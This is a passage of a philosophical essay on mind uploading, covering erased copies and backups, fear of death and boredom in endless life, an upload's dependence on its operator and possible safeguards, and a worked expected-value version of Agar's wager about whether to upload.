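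Nichols and colleagues suspect the monastics still feel like lasting selves, whatever they believe. Remembering your first kiss makes it seem that the kiss happened to you, even if you think no self has lasted from then until now. Buddhist philosophers similarly distinguish a mistaken belief in the self, which argument can remove, from an instinctive attachment to it, which takes prolonged meditation to dislodge. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the doctrine may work for people who have practised it for decades.

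An upload would have the same kind of memories, so it would probably have the same stubborn feeling of being someone who lasts. In *What counts as death?*, Holden Karnofsky applies Parfit's basic idea to digital people and argues that it clears up most of the puzzles about copying. Perhaps it does, but an upload could accept the solution and still fear deletion. On Parfit's view, uploads could take comfort in having a successor who remembers their life, which most dying people don't have. How much comfort depends on what the successor remembers.

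### A copy erased at six in the evening

Suppose an operator saves Ruth's upload at midnight, keeps one file as a backup, and starts a copy running. The copy has breakfast, makes up with a sister after a long quarrel, and learns half a song. At six in the evening the operator erases the copy and starts the backup, which thinks it is still midnight.

From the outside, this looks like eighteen hours of amnesia. People with transient global amnesia stop forming memories for several hours and are left with a permanent gap. They recover, and nobody thinks of the gap as a death. If Ruth had lived for 50 years, the missing hours would be about 0.004% of her life. Her husband would notice little, except that he would have to tell her that she and her sister are friends again.

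Deletion differs from amnesia in two ways. Amnesia often leaves something behind, because people can keep a skill or a feeling without remembering how they got it. Someone who forgot the reconciliation might still feel warmer towards her sister, but the backup would be as angry as it was at midnight. More importantly, a person with amnesia is still awake after six and can look forward to dinner, even though she won't remember her afternoon. No experience after six continues from the copy's last minute, because the backup would be the same whatever the copy had done that day.

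The copy is in much the same position as Parfit's traveller with the damaged heart, who will die within days while his duplicate lives on. Even someone who thinks that memory and character are all that matter has to admit that the backup continues from their shared state at midnight, without the day the copy has lived since. Ruth's husband has lost a day with her, but the copy at one minute to six seems to face something closer to death.

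A copy that didn't know it would be erased that day would feel no dread, and instant erasure wouldn't hurt. If it did know, it might spend the whole day in dread. Keeping the plan secret would prevent that distress, but it would mean deceiving the copy about the most important fact of its day.

### Partial deaths

Sandberg told Live Science that emulations could have "partial deaths". Death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly stops someone's experience and identity. An upload that takes a risk, dies and is restored from a backup loses only the memories made since that backup. Linssen and Lemmens also conclude that death would become a matter of degree, and that more would be lost with an older backup.

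In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious artificial person who dies in a parachuting accident at 35 and is restored from a five-month-old backup. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August, and she has to retake her knitting course. If the last backup were ten years old, the loss would be much more serious. If it dated from when she was five, the child who woke up would probably grow into somebody quite different.

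Those losses are about 1%, 29% and 86% of Shriya's life. But counting years can mislead, because people don't change at a steady rate. Losing the month in which she had a child might be worse for her than losing three quiet years at the office.

These cases suggest that frequent backups are a good remedy for the fear of a future accident but help less once one is under way. They help Shriya before she jumps, when she can expect that someone with nearly all her memories will be alive next week. Once her parachute has failed, she is in the same position as the copy at one minute to six, and the fall is just as frightening.

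### Copies made for an hour's work

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects uploads to make short-lived copies of themselves all the time, which he calls "spurs". An upload would create a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur would end or retire by the end of the day, often after a task lasting about an hour. He predicts that uploads would regard a spur's end not as death but as "a part of them they choose not to remember".

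In a talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson compares it to going to a party after taking a drug that will stop you from remembering the party. You could think that you were about to die, or just that you wouldn't remember the party. He expects uploads to take the second attitude because it would help them get along in their world. He is predicting which attitudes would spread under competition, and the prediction would hold even if the attitude were mistaken. His uploads also come mostly from about a thousand unusually productive people, so we could infer little from their calm about how Ruth would feel.

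The party comparison also has a weakness. Real drugs of this kind stop the brain from storing memories, but the same brain survives the party, so the partygoer can expect later experiences that the spur can't.

Another of Hanson's examples shows how misleading an upload's memories could be. A worker remembers 20 years of working two hours a day and having the rest of the day off, but a thousand copies went to work each morning and only one continued to the next day. Together they worked 2,000 hours a day, so over 99% of their waking time was work. Each copy starts the day remembering some 7,300 days on which it finished the job and went home, though its chance of going home today is one in a thousand.

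Over those 20 years, about 7.3 million copies would have ended. If one in a thousand panicked at the end, there would be roughly one panic a day, and the surviving worker wouldn't remember any of them. The worker could truthfully report never having minded the arrangement. Survivors' testimony is therefore poor evidence about how short-lived copies feel, and somebody would need to ask the copies themselves just before they ended.

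An operator could avoid much of this by storing the copies instead of erasing them. A spur that trusted the operator to wake it again one day would face something more like sleep.

### Whether identical copies count separately

Someone might reply that the loss of a copy hardly matters when so many similar ones exist. Kent examines a version of this idea by imagining Alice, who is 21 and dying of a disease that has spared her brain. Programmers could emulate the rest of her life N times, in sealed computers that give every run the same experiences, or they could emulate N different people once each. None of the Alices would know about the others.

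Kent names two intuitions against running Alice repeatedly. "Replication futility" is the view that repeating her life adds no value, because the universe already contains it. "Replication inferiority" is the weaker view that N Alices are worth less than N different people. Kent finds it hard not to feel that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. He adds that tiny differences between the Alices, such as a patch of colour that is briefly the wrong shade, shouldn't change this judgment much.

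Kent's examples are good lives, and the intuitions are less attractive when applied to pain. If an operator runs the same agonising hour on a thousand computers, it is hard to believe that the last 999 runs do no harm. Bostrom (2006) counts experiences rather than people, and argues that two brains in the same state have two experiences. The difficulty of counting minds gives the opposing view some support. Kent notes that if only the information processing matters, one could ask whether splitting every wire in a circuit lengthwise would turn it into two computers running two minds.

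Neither intuition gives much reason to erase Ruth's copy at six. The copy's day differed from anybody else's by more than a shade of colour. Also, Kent is asking which lives are worth creating, and someone whose life wasn't especially worth creating may still want to go on living.

### Whether uploads would still fear death

An upload with many backups might live for thousands of years, but Linssen and Lemmens argue that it would still be anxious about death. Engineers can make its destruction very unlikely, but not impossible. With no ageing body and fewer funerals, the upload would be reminded of death less often. But news of a war, an economic crisis or a computer virus could remind it of the danger, just as terrorism frightens people who are very unlikely to encounter it. Linssen and Lemmens also expect people to get used to any level of safety and then want more.

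They quote the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who thought that an accident depriving a man of 900 years would be ten times more absurd, and so more threatening, than one depriving him of 90. A small calculation makes this more precise. If an upload has the same chance h of destruction every year, its expected remaining life is 1/h years. The expected loss from one year's risk is then

h × 1/h = 1 year,

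however small h is. At a risk of 1% a year, the upload has a 1% chance of losing about 100 years. At 0.1%, it has a 0.1% chance of losing about 1,000. Someone whose fear followed the expected loss would get no relief from the extra safety.

People's fear doesn't follow any such formula closely. There is some evidence that the amount at stake matters, since in the survey by Nichols and colleagues older Hindus and Americans feared self-annihilation less than younger ones, although they were closer to death. A 40-year difference in age went with a difference of more than one point on the seven-point scale. The survey doesn't show why older people were calmer. If the reason was that they had less life left to lose, an upload would never reach that stage, but if it was that they had done most of what they wanted to do, an upload might reach it and stay there.

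Linssen and Lemmens also describe an experiment in which Jim Blascovich and Jeremy Bailenson told participants that they would make a virtual likeness of each person and keep it for generations in a university's "digital vault". When participants learned afterwards that nobody would save the likenesses, they were so angry that the researchers felt they had to stop the study. Evidently people can become attached even to a form of survival that preserves none of their memories or thoughts. But the participants may have been angry mainly about the lie, and losing a keepsake is very different from expecting one's own deletion.

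Linssen and Lemmens also connect the fear of death with frustration at the limits of having a body, which an upload would meet every day in its simulated one. This part of their argument is less convincing, because someone annoyed by a clumsy simulated hand isn't necessarily thinking about death. The rest of the argument gives good reason to expect that uploads would still fear death sometimes, but it doesn't show that they would fear it as much as we do.

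### Endless life and boredom

An upload might instead live too long. In a 1973 essay, Bernard Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who took an elixir at 42 and has stayed that age for 300 years. She is now bored and indifferent to everything, so she refuses to take the elixir again, and dies. Williams thought anyone who lived long enough would eventually feel as she did.

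Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a symphony. Wanting to avoid toothache doesn't count, because it matters only if you are going to be alive anyway. Williams argued that a person with a settled character has a limited range of categorical desires, and in an endless life she would eventually satisfy them or tire of them. She could escape boredom by completely changing her character, repeatedly. But then it is unclear why she should now want that distant life, which would serve the desires of someone very unlike her.

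The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that many pleasures don't wear out. People finish with some projects for good, but they go back to music, food, sex and friendship after a rest and enjoy them as much as before. This seems right over a human lifetime, and nobody has lived long enough to test it further. Elina is also a poor example, because she has outlived everyone she loved and has to hide her age. She may be more lonely than bored, and uploads could avoid that loneliness by growing old in company.

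The other half of the argument is also open to doubt. A woman of 70 may share few of her ambitions with the girl she was at 15, but we don't usually think the girl had no reason to want to reach 70. If gradual change is acceptable over 55 years, Williams needs to explain why it is unacceptable over 5,000 years.

Uploads might have troubles of their own. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible after a few centuries of experience, so that older uploads can't compete with younger ones and have to retire. Linssen and Lemmens mention that brains may be unsuited to lives of several thousand years, because old memories could interfere with new ones. An upload running at a thousand times biological speed would also live Elina's 300 years in less than four months of outside time, and people outside would write very few new songs in those months.

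The obvious remedy is to give uploads a reliable way to end their lives when they have had enough. Williams's argument would then be no reason to refuse uploading, since an upload could have 500 good years and die before the bad ones. Linssen and Lemmens note that uploaded people would be trapped without this option, and Hanson expects uploads usually to have a right to suicide. Williams thought that we are fortunate to have the chance to die, and an upload that could end its life would keep that chance.

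But an upload that can choose deletion may not choose it at the right time. The monastics' answers suggest that people can hold every belief that ought to make death acceptable and still dread it, so a bored upload might stay alive for centuries because it was afraid to die. An upload might also make the worse mistake of choosing deletion during a depression that would have lifted, believing it had permanently lost interest in life. A long waiting period, company and treatment would help, and so would the option to be paused for 50 years and then reconsider.

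In another of Schwitzgebel's scenarios, the restored Shriya falls into a deep depression and ends her life, hoping that a new Shriya, started from a file saved before the depression, will be happier. He asks whether that is suicide. A bored upload could do the same, using a file saved in an earlier century. The restored upload would find everything fresh again, but the bored one wouldn't be there to enjoy it, and the boredom would probably return after another few hundred years.

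Backups also make it harder for an upload to end its life. It has to be sure that every copy of its file is gone, including those in other people's archives, and it needs an operator who will allow the deletion and won't run the file again.

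## Dependence on whoever runs the computer

An upload needs its operator's cooperation both to go on living and to die. The operator might be a hospital, an employer, a relative or someone who stole the file.

### What an operator could do

Suppose a company runs Ruth's upload. It could pause the upload mid-sentence and restart it a year later, and the upload wouldn't notice the gap until it learned the date. It could also run the upload so slowly that Ruth's husband aged visibly during one conversation. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time, so that it can interact properly with everyone else. He also warned that people might edit digital minds, erase them instantly or trade bootleg copies.

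Everything the upload sees and hears passes through the operator's software, so the operator could forge a letter from Ruth's husband or withhold a real one. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) adds that whoever runs a simulated world could cause disasters in it, bring back its dead, adjust its inhabitants' psychology, or return the whole world to a saved point.

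Copying would make manipulation easier. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that exact copies would let someone experiment to find a mind's psychological weaknesses. A company that wanted the upload it was running to sign away its savings could try a different lie on each of a thousand copies, then tell the upload the one that had worked best.

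Conquest could also be more profitable. An army that massacres a country's people destroys its economy, but Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker who replaces a population of digital minds and leaves the computers intact can keep the economic output.

### Being harmed and being afraid

An operator can harm an upload without distressing it, for example by erasing it without warning. If a thief ran a stolen copy, the copy might suffer terribly while the original remained content. An upload can also be distressed by worrying about what its operator could do to it, even if the operator is conscientious and never uses those powers to harm it.

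Hiding these powers from an upload would therefore spare it some fear but leave it in just as much danger. It might even increase the danger, because an upload that didn't know about the powers would have no reason to ask for protection.

Dependence alone doesn't make most people miserable. Locked-in patients need carers for almost everything, and many say they are happy. But an upload could be more vulnerable than these patients, because carers can't edit a patient's memories and a hospital has many staff who can report one another.

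A closer comparison is a patient's dependence on the company that made their implant. Around 2019 the American firm Second Sight, which was short of money, stopped supporting the retinal implants that had given more than 350 blind people some artificial vision. Users whose implants failed had no reliable way to get them repaired. An upload whose operator went bankrupt could stop running altogether.

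### Chomanski's argument

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, asks whether it is wrong to create someone so dependent. He takes his definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, for whom B is vulnerable to A if three things are true:

1. B lacks something that it needs in order to flourish.
2. B can get it only from A.
3. A is free to withhold it.

An upload needs computing time. If only one company can run it, and the company can stop whenever it likes, all three conditions hold for what Chomanski calls extreme vulnerability. Chomanski also relaxes each condition to allow for degrees. One party is less vulnerable to another if more people could supply what it needs, if the thing supplied is helpful rather than essential, or if rules limit the other party's freedom to refuse.

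Having several operators protects an upload from refusal only to the extent that they decide independently. If each of n operators has a probability r of refusing to run an upload, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them refuse is rⁿ. With r = 0.1, that is 10% for one operator and 0.1% for three. If the three always make the same decision, it stays at 10%.

Chomanski compares an upload to a very small child, who depends on others for survival and whose life they can easily upend. Children outgrow this position, but an upload with an adult's mind might stay in it for as long as it exists. Adults also make themselves vulnerable when they fall in love or board a plane. Chomanski replies that they choose to, and that their vulnerability is usually smaller and briefer, while nobody can ask an upload for its consent before it exists. His point about consent depends on personal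 identity. If Ruth's upload is Ruth, then she chose to become vulnerable, much as a passenger does, though her vulnerability may never end.

To work out whether creating such a person is wrong, Chomanski imagines a device hidden in someone's body. Whoever holds the controls can change her mood, character and intelligence, or kill her at the press of a button.

1. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. She will have the device in her body, and a man called Balthasar will have the only controls.
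2. Suppose that everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires. Then the genie may make the offer and Balthasar may accept it, and nobody needs to check on him.
3. Suppose instead that people there are thoroughly selfish and often enjoy cruelty. Then the offer and the acceptance are both wrong. Inspectors and courts wouldn't help, because equally cruel people would run them.
4. The child is equally vulnerable in both worlds, so her vulnerability doesn't settle whether creating her is wrong. That depends on what people are likely to do with their power over her.
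5. Real people are mostly self-interested and often ignorant. Whether scientists may create uploads therefore depends on whether institutions can make it in people's own interest to treat uploads well.

This argument about abuse is convincing, but it leaves out fear. Even in the just world, a girl who found out about the device might be terrified until she understood how reliable Balthasar was. The embryo also has no other chance of a life, so it is a good comparison for a dying person considering a scan but a poor one for a healthy person, who would be giving up a life that nobody else controls.

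### One protector or several

Chomanski doubts that a single authority could protect uploads, because its staff would be as imperfect as the operators. Companies might gain undue influence over the office that licensed them. He cites studies in which mandatory reporting and child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and he notes that researchers lack workable ways to measure how well ethics boards protect research subjects. Citizens could in principle challenge bad policies, but he expects few voters to look into how the government treats uploads.

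Chomanski prefers private protection agencies that compete for uploads as customers. Uploads would pay from their earnings and could leave an agency that served them badly. The agencies would have a reason to search for mistreated uploads, since each one would be a potential customer, and they might find secret laboratories by their energy use. Uploads could also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes. He presents both ideas as sketches.

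They suit an upload that has marketable skills and a reliable link to the outside world. An upload with a damaged memory may earn nothing, and even a skilled one may earn little if employers can get a copy of someone more obliging. Bostrom and Shulman warn that, because employers would want compliant workers, one unusually compliant person could copy themselves enough times to form an "enormous exploited underclass". Competition could then reward operators for having submissive uploads rather than happy ones.

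An operator that controls what an upload perceives could also block offers from competitors. It might pretend to transfer the upload to a competitor while keeping it on the same machine and changing what it sees.

A genuine transfer has a problem of its own. A tenant who moves house gets away from the landlord, but moving an upload means copying a file, and the old operator might keep one. If each operator has a probability a of secretly keeping a copy and abusing it, the chance that at least one of n operators does so is

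1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If a is 1%, the chance is nearly 10% after ten operators and about 40% after fifty. Having many operators to choose from makes an upload safer, but each new one it uses adds risk, and the copy left behind would remember deciding to leave.

Governments might also compete for research by narrowing their definition of abuse. Chomanski admits this in a footnote and says he isn't sure how to prevent it. If an operator refused to release an upload, a protection agency could hardly free it without a court order or a raid, so agencies would also need help from outside the market. Competition therefore seems more useful alongside a general law against abuse than in place of one. The poor results of child protection services show that public agencies can fail, but we can't tell whether a competitive market in child protection would do better, because nobody has tried one.

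Chomanski concedes that competition probably wouldn't protect emulated animals, which can't sign contracts. He suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, though he notes that this would give potential plaintiffs a financial interest in abuse. The arrangement might also help human uploads too confused to complain.

### What an operator owes

Schwitzgebel and Garza consider whether someone with so much power over a mind would have the duties of an employer, a parent or a god. They think a god may be the best comparison when that person has profound control over the mind's features and environment. The person would then have a god's obligations, probably including a duty to make sure that nobody in the simulation suffers needlessly.

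An upload would have reason to resent an operator who deleted it to save on electricity, even if the operator said it should be grateful to have existed at all. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer a similar objection about a robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. Its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead, and tells the robot that it has had two good years. They compare the owner to Ana and Vijay, who give their son eight happy years and then painlessly kill him so that they can afford a boat. Ana and Vijay wouldn't have had a child if they had known they would have to support him until he was 18, but that doesn't excuse killing him.

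These duties also apply to people who buy or adopt a mind from someone else, so a company that took over Ruth's operator would inherit obligations to her upload. An operator's duties are less clear when it has run out of money. Pausing the upload and looking for another operator seems a reasonable minimum, since storing an upload costs much less than running it.

An operator could also edit the upload so that it stops worrying about the operator's power. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza are especially worried that people will create minds that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators. An upload edited to trust its operator completely would be calm but easier to exploit.

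### Revival into hostile hands

Some people may hand over their brains for preservation long before anyone can emulate them. The biostasis practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues thought emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first, so fears about who will revive the frozen dead also apply to uploading.

In *Cryonics for all?*, Thau (2020) considers whether governments should fund, encourage or even require cryonics. Thau defends such policies against objections based on cost, population and autonomy, and thinks the most serious objection is that the people who revive the dead might make them suffer.

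Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, defines a "Trap Situation" as one in which a person's life has permanently stopped being worth living, but the person can't end it. In one example, a company runs an upload at 10,000 times biological speed, so 50 years outside feel like 500,000 years to the upload. The upload finds its virtual world unbearably tedious, but the company doesn't let residents of this world kill themselves because they are profitable. The example is an exception to a frequent claim by defenders of cryonics that people who dislike the future can always commit suicide.

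An operator doesn't have to be greedy for someone to be trapped. Story points out that a virtual world might ban suicide for generally sound reasons, and that the ban could be disastrous for someone from the distant past who was very unlike the other residents. An earlier essay by Story (2022), also titled *Cryonics*, imagines researchers who revive a person from the 21st century, study them by barbaric methods, and keep them alive because so few specimens exist.

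Nobody knows how likely any of this is. In the forum thread *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, one reader asked why anyone would revive strangers for unpleasant work when they could make new minds that didn't mind it. Some replies described harm without malice. Someone has to be the subject of the first attempted revival, and if people could download brain files, children might run them to learn the software and search companies might make them read every page on the internet. Others feared torture by people who wanted to punish past generations for their sins. Carelessness seems the more plausible danger, because it requires only an easily obtained file and someone who doesn't think of it as a person.

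The thread's main proposal is an "out-clause" listing when the storage company must end a person's preservation, such as when a malevolent dictator's army is about to take over. This would help only if the danger developed slowly and the company was still able and legally allowed to carry it out. Another contributor would rather delay revival than cancel it, since bad times may pass.

Chomanski suggests that if people survive uploading, they could hire protectors before the scan. Cryonics contracts are a discouraging precedent. *Cryopreservation and current legal problems* warns that organisations may be promising services they face no penalty for failing to provide. A client who is dead or frozen can't complain, so a contract would need to give a living person or an institution the right to enforce it.

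### Which safeguards would also reduce fear

A safeguard will calm an upload only if the upload has reason to trust it, and a dishonest operator could forge a certificate or simulate an inspector. Before the scan, the person being uploaded can investigate more freely, by visiting the operator and choosing friends to hold the operator to account, and the upload would remember doing this. A pleasant life so far would also be some evidence that the operator is decent, but it wouldn't show that nobody had stolen a copy.

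Encryption protects a stored file well, because a thief can't run it without the key. The original could divide the key among five friends so that any three could unlock the file. If each friend independently had a 10% chance of being dishonest, the chance that three or more were dishonest would be under 1%. An upload that remembered choosing those friends could reasonably worry less about theft.

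An upload is harder to protect while it is running, because an ordinary computer has to decode the model to update it. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, suggests encrypted simulation, in which the data would stay encoded throughout, or tamper-resistant hardware. Either might stop an operator from reading or editing the upload's thoughts, but the operator could still switch off the power. Bostrom and Shulman point out that encryption could also hide abuse. If a thief got the key, nobody outside could see what was happening to the copy.

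Inspection would deal with that problem but would reduce privacy somewhat. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that has full access to a computer, reports any crime, and then deletes its memories of everything else. Its code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. If the inspector could feel, though, wiping its memory would raise the same worry as erasing Ruth's copy at six in the evening. Inspections would deter abuse even if uploads didn't know about them, but they would reduce fear mainly if an upload could ask for one and have a trusted friend outside confirm that it had happened.

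Bostrom and Shulman also suggest a check on editing, in which an earlier saved version of a mind examines a change and can veto it. This is better than asking the edited upload, which might approve of the change only because of the edit. An upload might fear editing less if it knew that a saved version of its present self could veto changes, as long as the operator couldn't tamper with that version.

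Legal personhood would let an upload own its hardware, sign contracts and sue its operator. Sandberg favours protecting that hardware by law, or letting the upload own it, because it is in a sense the upload's body. Chomanski objects that the people enforcing such rights would be no more trustworthy than anyone else. The same is true of the people who enforce any law, but the law against murder still protects people fairly well.

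Legislators may be reluctant to grant personhood while they are unsure whether uploads can feel. *Full Rights Dilemma* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) argues that when it is debatable whether a system is a person, granting it full rights risks sacrificing human interests for nothing, while refusing risks wronging it terribly. Idaho and Utah have laws against legal personhood for artificial intelligence, and a court might have to decide whether they cover uploads. A narrower law against cruelty to emulations could come sooner. It would reduce the risk of abuse, but an upload that couldn't go to court itself would still depend on somebody else noticing the abuse.

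A right to move would ease the fear of being stuck with one operator, especially if the upload could privately ask people outside to arrange the move. Tamper-resistant hardware could limit the danger from leftover copies by allowing a file to run on only one machine at a time and deleting the old version after a transfer. The upload would have to trust the hardware's maker, but no longer every operator it had used.

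The most calming safeguard for an upload would probably be a guaranteed exit, meaning a way to end its life that the operator can't block. This would limit how bad things could get, and there is some evidence that people find an exit reassuring even if they don't use it. Around 1970, the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed volunteers to bursts of loud noise. They told some of them that they could press a button to stop it, but that the researchers would prefer they didn't. Afterwards, those who had left the button alone persisted longer with unsolvable puzzles than people who had heard the same noise without a button. The noise lasted less than half an hour, so the study is only weak evidence about how people would cope with a century on a server.

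Taking an exit away might be worse than never offering one. In a 1976 study by Richard Schulz, residents of a retirement home did better when they could control or predict a student's visits. After the visits stopped, those residents declined more than the others. An operator should therefore offer an exit only if it is sure it can keep it available.

Hardware could give an upload a way to end its life by shutting the upload down unless it renewed its consent every month. The operator might still get that consent by editing or threatening the upload, so the upload's friends could investigate if it seemed to consent too readily. If the upload chose to end its life, they would also have to check that the operator had erased it and not just paused it.

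## Whether to upload, and whether to develop the technology

A healthy person who agrees to destructive scanning gives up a life that is going well for one that may contain no experience. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that this is a bad bet even for someone who is fairly sure uploading will work. He calls the argument Searle's Wager and models it on Blaise Pascal's argument that doubters should bet on God.

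The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to move their minds into computers and become vastly more intelligent. John Searle thinks a computer can't have a mind. He imagined sitting in a room with a rule book for choosing which Chinese characters to write in reply to the ones people passed in. His answers could convince a native speaker that he understood Chinese, although he didn't. Searle concluded that a computer understands nothing, because it also handles symbols by following rules. Agar asks what you should do if you aren't certain whether Kurzweil or Searle is right.

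| Your choice | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | You live, with improvements that leave your brain intact | The same |
| Upload | You live longer, with far greater powers | You die, and an unconscious machine replaces you |

Let p be the chance that the upload feels, L the value of a successful uploaded life, and B the value of the biological life you would give up. If nothing else can go wrong, uploading is the better bet only if

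p × L > B.

Agar suggests that someone who would argue hard for Kurzweil's view might still put the probability that it is right at only 0.8. For uploading to be worthwhile, the uploaded life would then have to be worth more than 1.25 times the biological one.

Agar doubts that an uploaded life would be worth that much more. He thinks medicine is likely to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add years to people's lives faster than the years go by, before anyone can upload. He therefore expects people to have very long biological lives by then. He also thinks uploading would add little to their satisfaction. Most of us would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million buys most of what we want. Similarly, a healthy biological life of several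 centuries would satisfy most of our present desires. Greatly increased intelligence might remove some of those desires, such as the desire to look after one's children.

The point about desires is a persuasive reason not to become a superintelligence, but an upload could stay much as it was and value the extra years. The prediction about medicine is a guess, and if it is wrong, the wager is much weaker.

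### Replies to the wager

In an earlier version of the argument, Agar held that any chance of death above zero made uploading irrational. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, replies that such a rule can't guide anyone, because too many ordinary actions, such as crossing the road, might kill you. Levy also thinks the risk of death from uploading is lower than Agar supposes.

Agar accepted that the size of the risk matters. Pascal could ignore probabilities because his wager offered an infinite reward, but even a long uploaded life is finite. Agar then defended his estimate of the risk by appealing to "epistemic modesty", the principle that you should take seriously the possibility that people who disagree with you are right if they know as much about the question as you do and have no ulterior motive.

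Danaher (2014), in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky? (Part Three)*, describes a thought experiment that Agar used to support his wager argument. An omniscient being offers you a bet on your main philosophical beliefs, with a small cash prize if they are true and death if they are false. Agar is confident of physicalism but wouldn't bet his life on it. Danaher objects that the thought experiment only restates the wager. The small prize also makes the bet easy to refuse, and someone offered several extra centuries of life might answer differently.

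Levy's other objection is that a biologically enhanced person of the future, deciding whether to upload, might see the benefits quite differently from us, as a millionaire thinks differently about another million. Agar replies that we can't be moved now by desires we don't yet have. That is a reasonable answer for us, but the enhanced person will have those desires when she decides.

A trial run might not reduce the uncertainty. Agar imagines surgeons temporarily replacing the part of your brain that does arithmetic with an electronic implant and asking you whether multiplying five by five feels any different. He doubts that you could tell, because you would mostly be aware of the answer, which would come to you either way. A trial on a part of the brain that produces pain would be more relevant to distress, but a perfect implant would leave your report unchanged whether or not it produced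 any feeling.

### When someone is about to die

Agar makes an exception for some people with a terminal illness. If a patient has a few weeks left and no treatment, B is close to zero, and Agar accepts that uploading could be rational. The essay *Killed by bad philosophy* goes much further, predicting that our grandchildren will wonder why we let ourselves die when we could have had our brains preserved and later uploaded.

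Danaher finds Agar's treatment of timing confusing. Agar says his argument depends on longevity treatments being likely to arrive before uploading. But by the time a patient has to decide whether to upload, she will know whether those treatments have arrived. If they haven't, the earlier expectation that they would doesn't help her. She might still choose a treatment that would give her another six months, hoping that a better treatment would arrive in that time. Danaher points out that the chance of a long uploaded life could be worth more than those months.

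A dying patient can often avoid the choice by waiting until death and having the brain preserved for scanning later. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, an online discussion of Agar's paper, observes that being frozen while healthy would be the same kind of gamble as destructive scanning. A patient frozen after a natural death loses almost nothing by it. But a brain begins to deteriorate within minutes of losing its blood supply, so waiting might make the copy worse. Scanning the patient before death would avoid that damage but kill her. Sandberg told Live Science that this would amount to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

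Agar says that a terminal patient has little or nothing to lose by uploading. That is true if the worst outcome is death, which is coming anyway. But the upload might instead live in misery for centuries, an outcome that isn't in Agar's table.

### A worked example

Distress can be added to the calculation. Keep p, L and B as before. Let q be the chance that the upload is you, if it feels. Let d be the chance that it is in lasting distress, if it feels, and D the badness of a distressed uploaded life. The value of being uploaded, for you, is then

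p × q × [(1 − d)L − dD].

Suppose p is 0.6, q is 0.5, L is 100 and D is 500, with L and D measured in years of good life. A D of 500 means that you would give up 500 good years to avoid a distressed uploaded life. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

| Chance of lasting distress (d) | Value to you | Value to whoever the upload is |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 60 |
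| 10% | 12 | 24 |
| 17% | About 0 | About 0 |
| 20% | −6 | −12 |
| 30% | −24 | −48 |

The last column leaves out q, which matters only to you.

The value changes from positive to negative at d = L/(L + D), which here is 100/600, or about 17%. This threshold does not depend on p or q. If you became more doubtful that the upload would be you and halved q, the gain of 12 would fall to 6 and the loss of 6 would fall to 3, but neither would change sign. So for a dying patient with nothing to give up, the decision depends mainly on how likely lasting distress is, and hardly at all on the doubts about feeling and identity.

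For a healthy person those doubts matter a lot, because the value has to exceed B. Even with no chance of distress it is only 30, so on these numbers anyone with more than 30 good years left should refuse. In general, the highest acceptable chance of distress is

d = (L − B/(pq))/(L + D).

For someone with ten good years left, that comes to about 11%.

Waiting is usually better than either refusing for good or uploading now. If d is 10%, a woman with 30 good years left would exchange them for an expected 12 by uploading today. If she lived 29 of those years first, she could expect 29 + 12 = 41 years, and the technology would probably have improved by then. The main danger of waiting is that an accident or dementia might destroy the parts of her brain that make her who she is.

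### Where the calculation fails

The result depends heavily on D, which could be much larger or smaller than 500. If the upload can reliably end its life, a distressed life might be short, and D might be only 20. The highest acceptable chance of distress for a dying patient would then rise from 17% to 83%. If the upload is trapped on a fast computer, D might be 10,000, and the highest acceptable chance would fall to 1%. For someone choosing an operator, a guarantee that the upload can end its life could therefore matter more than a modestly better scan.

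The formula also assumes that a distressed upload is as likely to be you as a contented one. That may be wrong, because errors in the copy could cause distress and also change its character. Suppose d is 20%, and the chance that the upload is you is 0.5 if it is well but only 0.2 if it is distressed. The value to you is then

0.6 × [(0.8 × 0.5 × 100) − (0.2 × 0.2 × 500)] = 12,

though the value to whoever the upload is remains −12. You would have a selfish reason to upload, but only because somebody else would probably suffer if it went wrong. That seems a poor reason to go ahead.

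Treating q as a probability assumes there is a fact about whether the upload is you. Someone who agrees with Parfit could instead read q as the proportion of what matters in survival that carries over, which might be close to 1. Brown's *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* (2024) defends the closest-continuer view and concludes that we could survive uploading and that uploading would be desirable. But being sure of survival would only raise the stakes. With d at 20%, setting q to 1 changes the value from −6 to −12.

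A person may also reasonably refuse a gamble that is good on average because its worst outcome is terrible. The formula counts only one upload. If abusive operators made a thousand copies of each person they mistreated and decent operators made one, mistreated copies would outnumber the others even if each person's chance of abuse were small.

Above all, nobody has data on d. The conditions most like an upload's, such as paralysis or a week in a virtual-reality headset, suggest what might go wrong but not how often. For the first uploads, any reasonable range of estimates for d would probably include 17%, so a dying patient couldn't be sure that uploading was a good bet. She could still improve her chances by insisting on a tested simulated body, an operator she trusts, and an exit.

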